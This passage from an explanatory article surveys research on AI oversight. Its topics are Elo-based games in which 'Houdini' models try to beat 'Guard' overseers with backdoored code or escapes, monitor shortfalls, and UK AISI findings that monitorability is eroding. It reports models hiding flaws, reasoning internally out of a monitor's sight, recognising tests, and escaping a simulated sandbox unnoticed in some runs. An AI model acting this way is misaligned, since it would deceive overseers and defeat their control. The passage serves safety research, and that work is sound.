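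The calculation also assumes that the sloping part of each line continues forever, although the theory behind it predicts that both lines eventually go flat. Oversight will work better than the figures suggest if the Houdinis' line flattens first, and worse if the Guards' line does. The Houdinis' line seems fairly likely to flatten first in Backdoor Code, because their gains came from producing more flaws that worked, and those gains must stop once nearly every attempt works. Models much stronger than those of early 2025 may also have learned to hide flaws better, in which case the old slope can't be used to predict their results.

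Engels and colleagues tested single steps rather than a whole chain, and multiplied the results as if the steps were independent. In practice, a failure at one step would leave an untrustworthy model in charge of the next. They acknowledge that this dependence could make errors larger or smaller. They also point out that Arena votes measure what people like as well as capability, that they told the Houdinis to misbehave rather than training them to, and that a game about escaping is very different from a real escape.

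These problems make the four percentages unreliable as forecasts. The large differences in slope between games are more useful, because they mean that no single number can describe how much a given capability gap weakens oversight.

### The same shape as the guessing game?

In the guessing game, prediction error rises fastest at small gaps and then levels off. With slopes of 1 and a single step, the chance that oversight fails looks like this:

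| Capability gap | Even game | Guard favoured by 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9% |
| 200 | 76% | 24% |
| 400 | 91% | 50% |
| 600 | 97% | 76% |
| 800 | 99% | 91% |

The even game follows much the same pattern as the guessing game, with most of the harm happening early. The first 200 points of the capability gap lower the overseer's chance of success more than the next 200 do. Both games also eventually settle into shrinking by a constant fraction. In the guessing game, the distance between the error and its ceiling shrinks by a third with every level, and in the oversight game, the chance of success eventually shrinks by nine tenths with every 400 points.

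When the game favours the Guard, failure follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as the gap widens. An overseer with this advantage can tolerate a moderate gap with few extra failures, which a level-k predictor in the guessing game never can. But if she saw failures rise from 9 to 24 percent over the first 200 points and expected the same increase over the next 200, she would predict 39 percent at 400 points, when the true figure would be 50 percent.

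The resemblance in the even game comes mostly from the formulas. Elo scores always produce an S-shaped curve, and an even game starts halfway up it. So the resemblance isn't evidence that overseers fail for the same reason as level-k predictors.

### Is the capability gap the right thing to measure?

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that capability is always the main limit on oversight. It compared the scores of nine language models acting as safety monitors with the best score the available information allowed. In the worst condition, the models fell short by 30 to 49 percentage points, and the more capable ones did not do detectably better. A 20-line program achieved the best possible score. Telling seven of the models what procedure to follow raised their average accuracy from 58.9 to 83.8 percent, which removed 61 percent of the shortfall.

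Those monitors could mostly do the job but didn't know what to look for. The study included only nine models, so it could have missed a small or moderate effect of capability. It also used a different task from the four games, so it doesn't refute their slopes. It does suggest that a developer with a failing monitor should try better instructions before concluding that she needs a stronger model. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) builds on the Elo framework more directly. It extends the original experiment, rather than repeating it, by using negotiations between mismatched models to test whether the stronger ones exploit their weaker supervisors.

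The overseer often isn't much weaker than the agent. Developers now typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) adds that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models, and that the monitors are now the main oversight of agents used internally. This can bring the capability gap close to zero. But a smaller gap only helps if the monitor is trustworthy, and a monitor built from the same model as the agent may share its faults.

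Nested chains remain largely theoretical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols, such as debate, in production.

### What the UK AI Security Institute expects

In May 2026 the Institute published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a broader assessment of whether oversight will become harder. The team interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities, reviewed the literature, and added their own analysis. They conclude that current oversight "rests on foundations that are likely to erode" unless developers act to prevent it.

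Researchers have identified more than twenty ways oversight could fail. The most important is that future models may do more of their reasoning internally, where no one can read it. The reasoning that today's models write out before they act is currently the most informative thing for a monitor to read. Models are also getting better at recognising tests. They may store memories in formats that people can't read, or keep learning after release, so that the model in use is no longer the one that evaluators examined.

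Overseers can fall back on watching what a model does, but that works best when the harm is obvious. Methods for reading a model's internal activity are promising, but according to the report, they aren't mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere.

The report's estimates are judgements, not measurements. In the report, a "likely" problem has a 55 to 75 percent chance of reaching the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. The experts disagreed on important points, including whether models that reason internally will replace today's and whether monitoring models' actions would be enough to prevent harm. In his personal comments on the report, Taylor writes that overseers today can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things, and he calls growing capability the dominant problem for the future.

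The report also covers a more modest kind of oversight than the Elo study does. Its ratings are about whether people can detect bad behaviour in the systems of the next few years, not systems far beyond human ability.

Some of the expected decline in monitorability has already begun. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked properties relevant to monitoring in the Institute's tests of new models and found that many were weakening, some faster than expected. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found something similar in the company's own models, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* As models got better at predicting text, they could solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and some kinds of training gave them more control over what they wrote. The researchers call both abilities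 imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor.

*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports some of the Institute's figures. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the tested models solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

The Institute also measured how often models could leave a simulated sandbox, a restricted computing environment, without alerting a monitor that saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected version, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off succeeded in 45 percent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it got out unnoticed in roughly 16 percent of all runs. The monitor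 still caught nearly all attempts that needed the most complicated actions. The newest model tested, code-named DERWENT, succeeded in 32 percent of its attempts, so the success rate doesn't rise with every new model.
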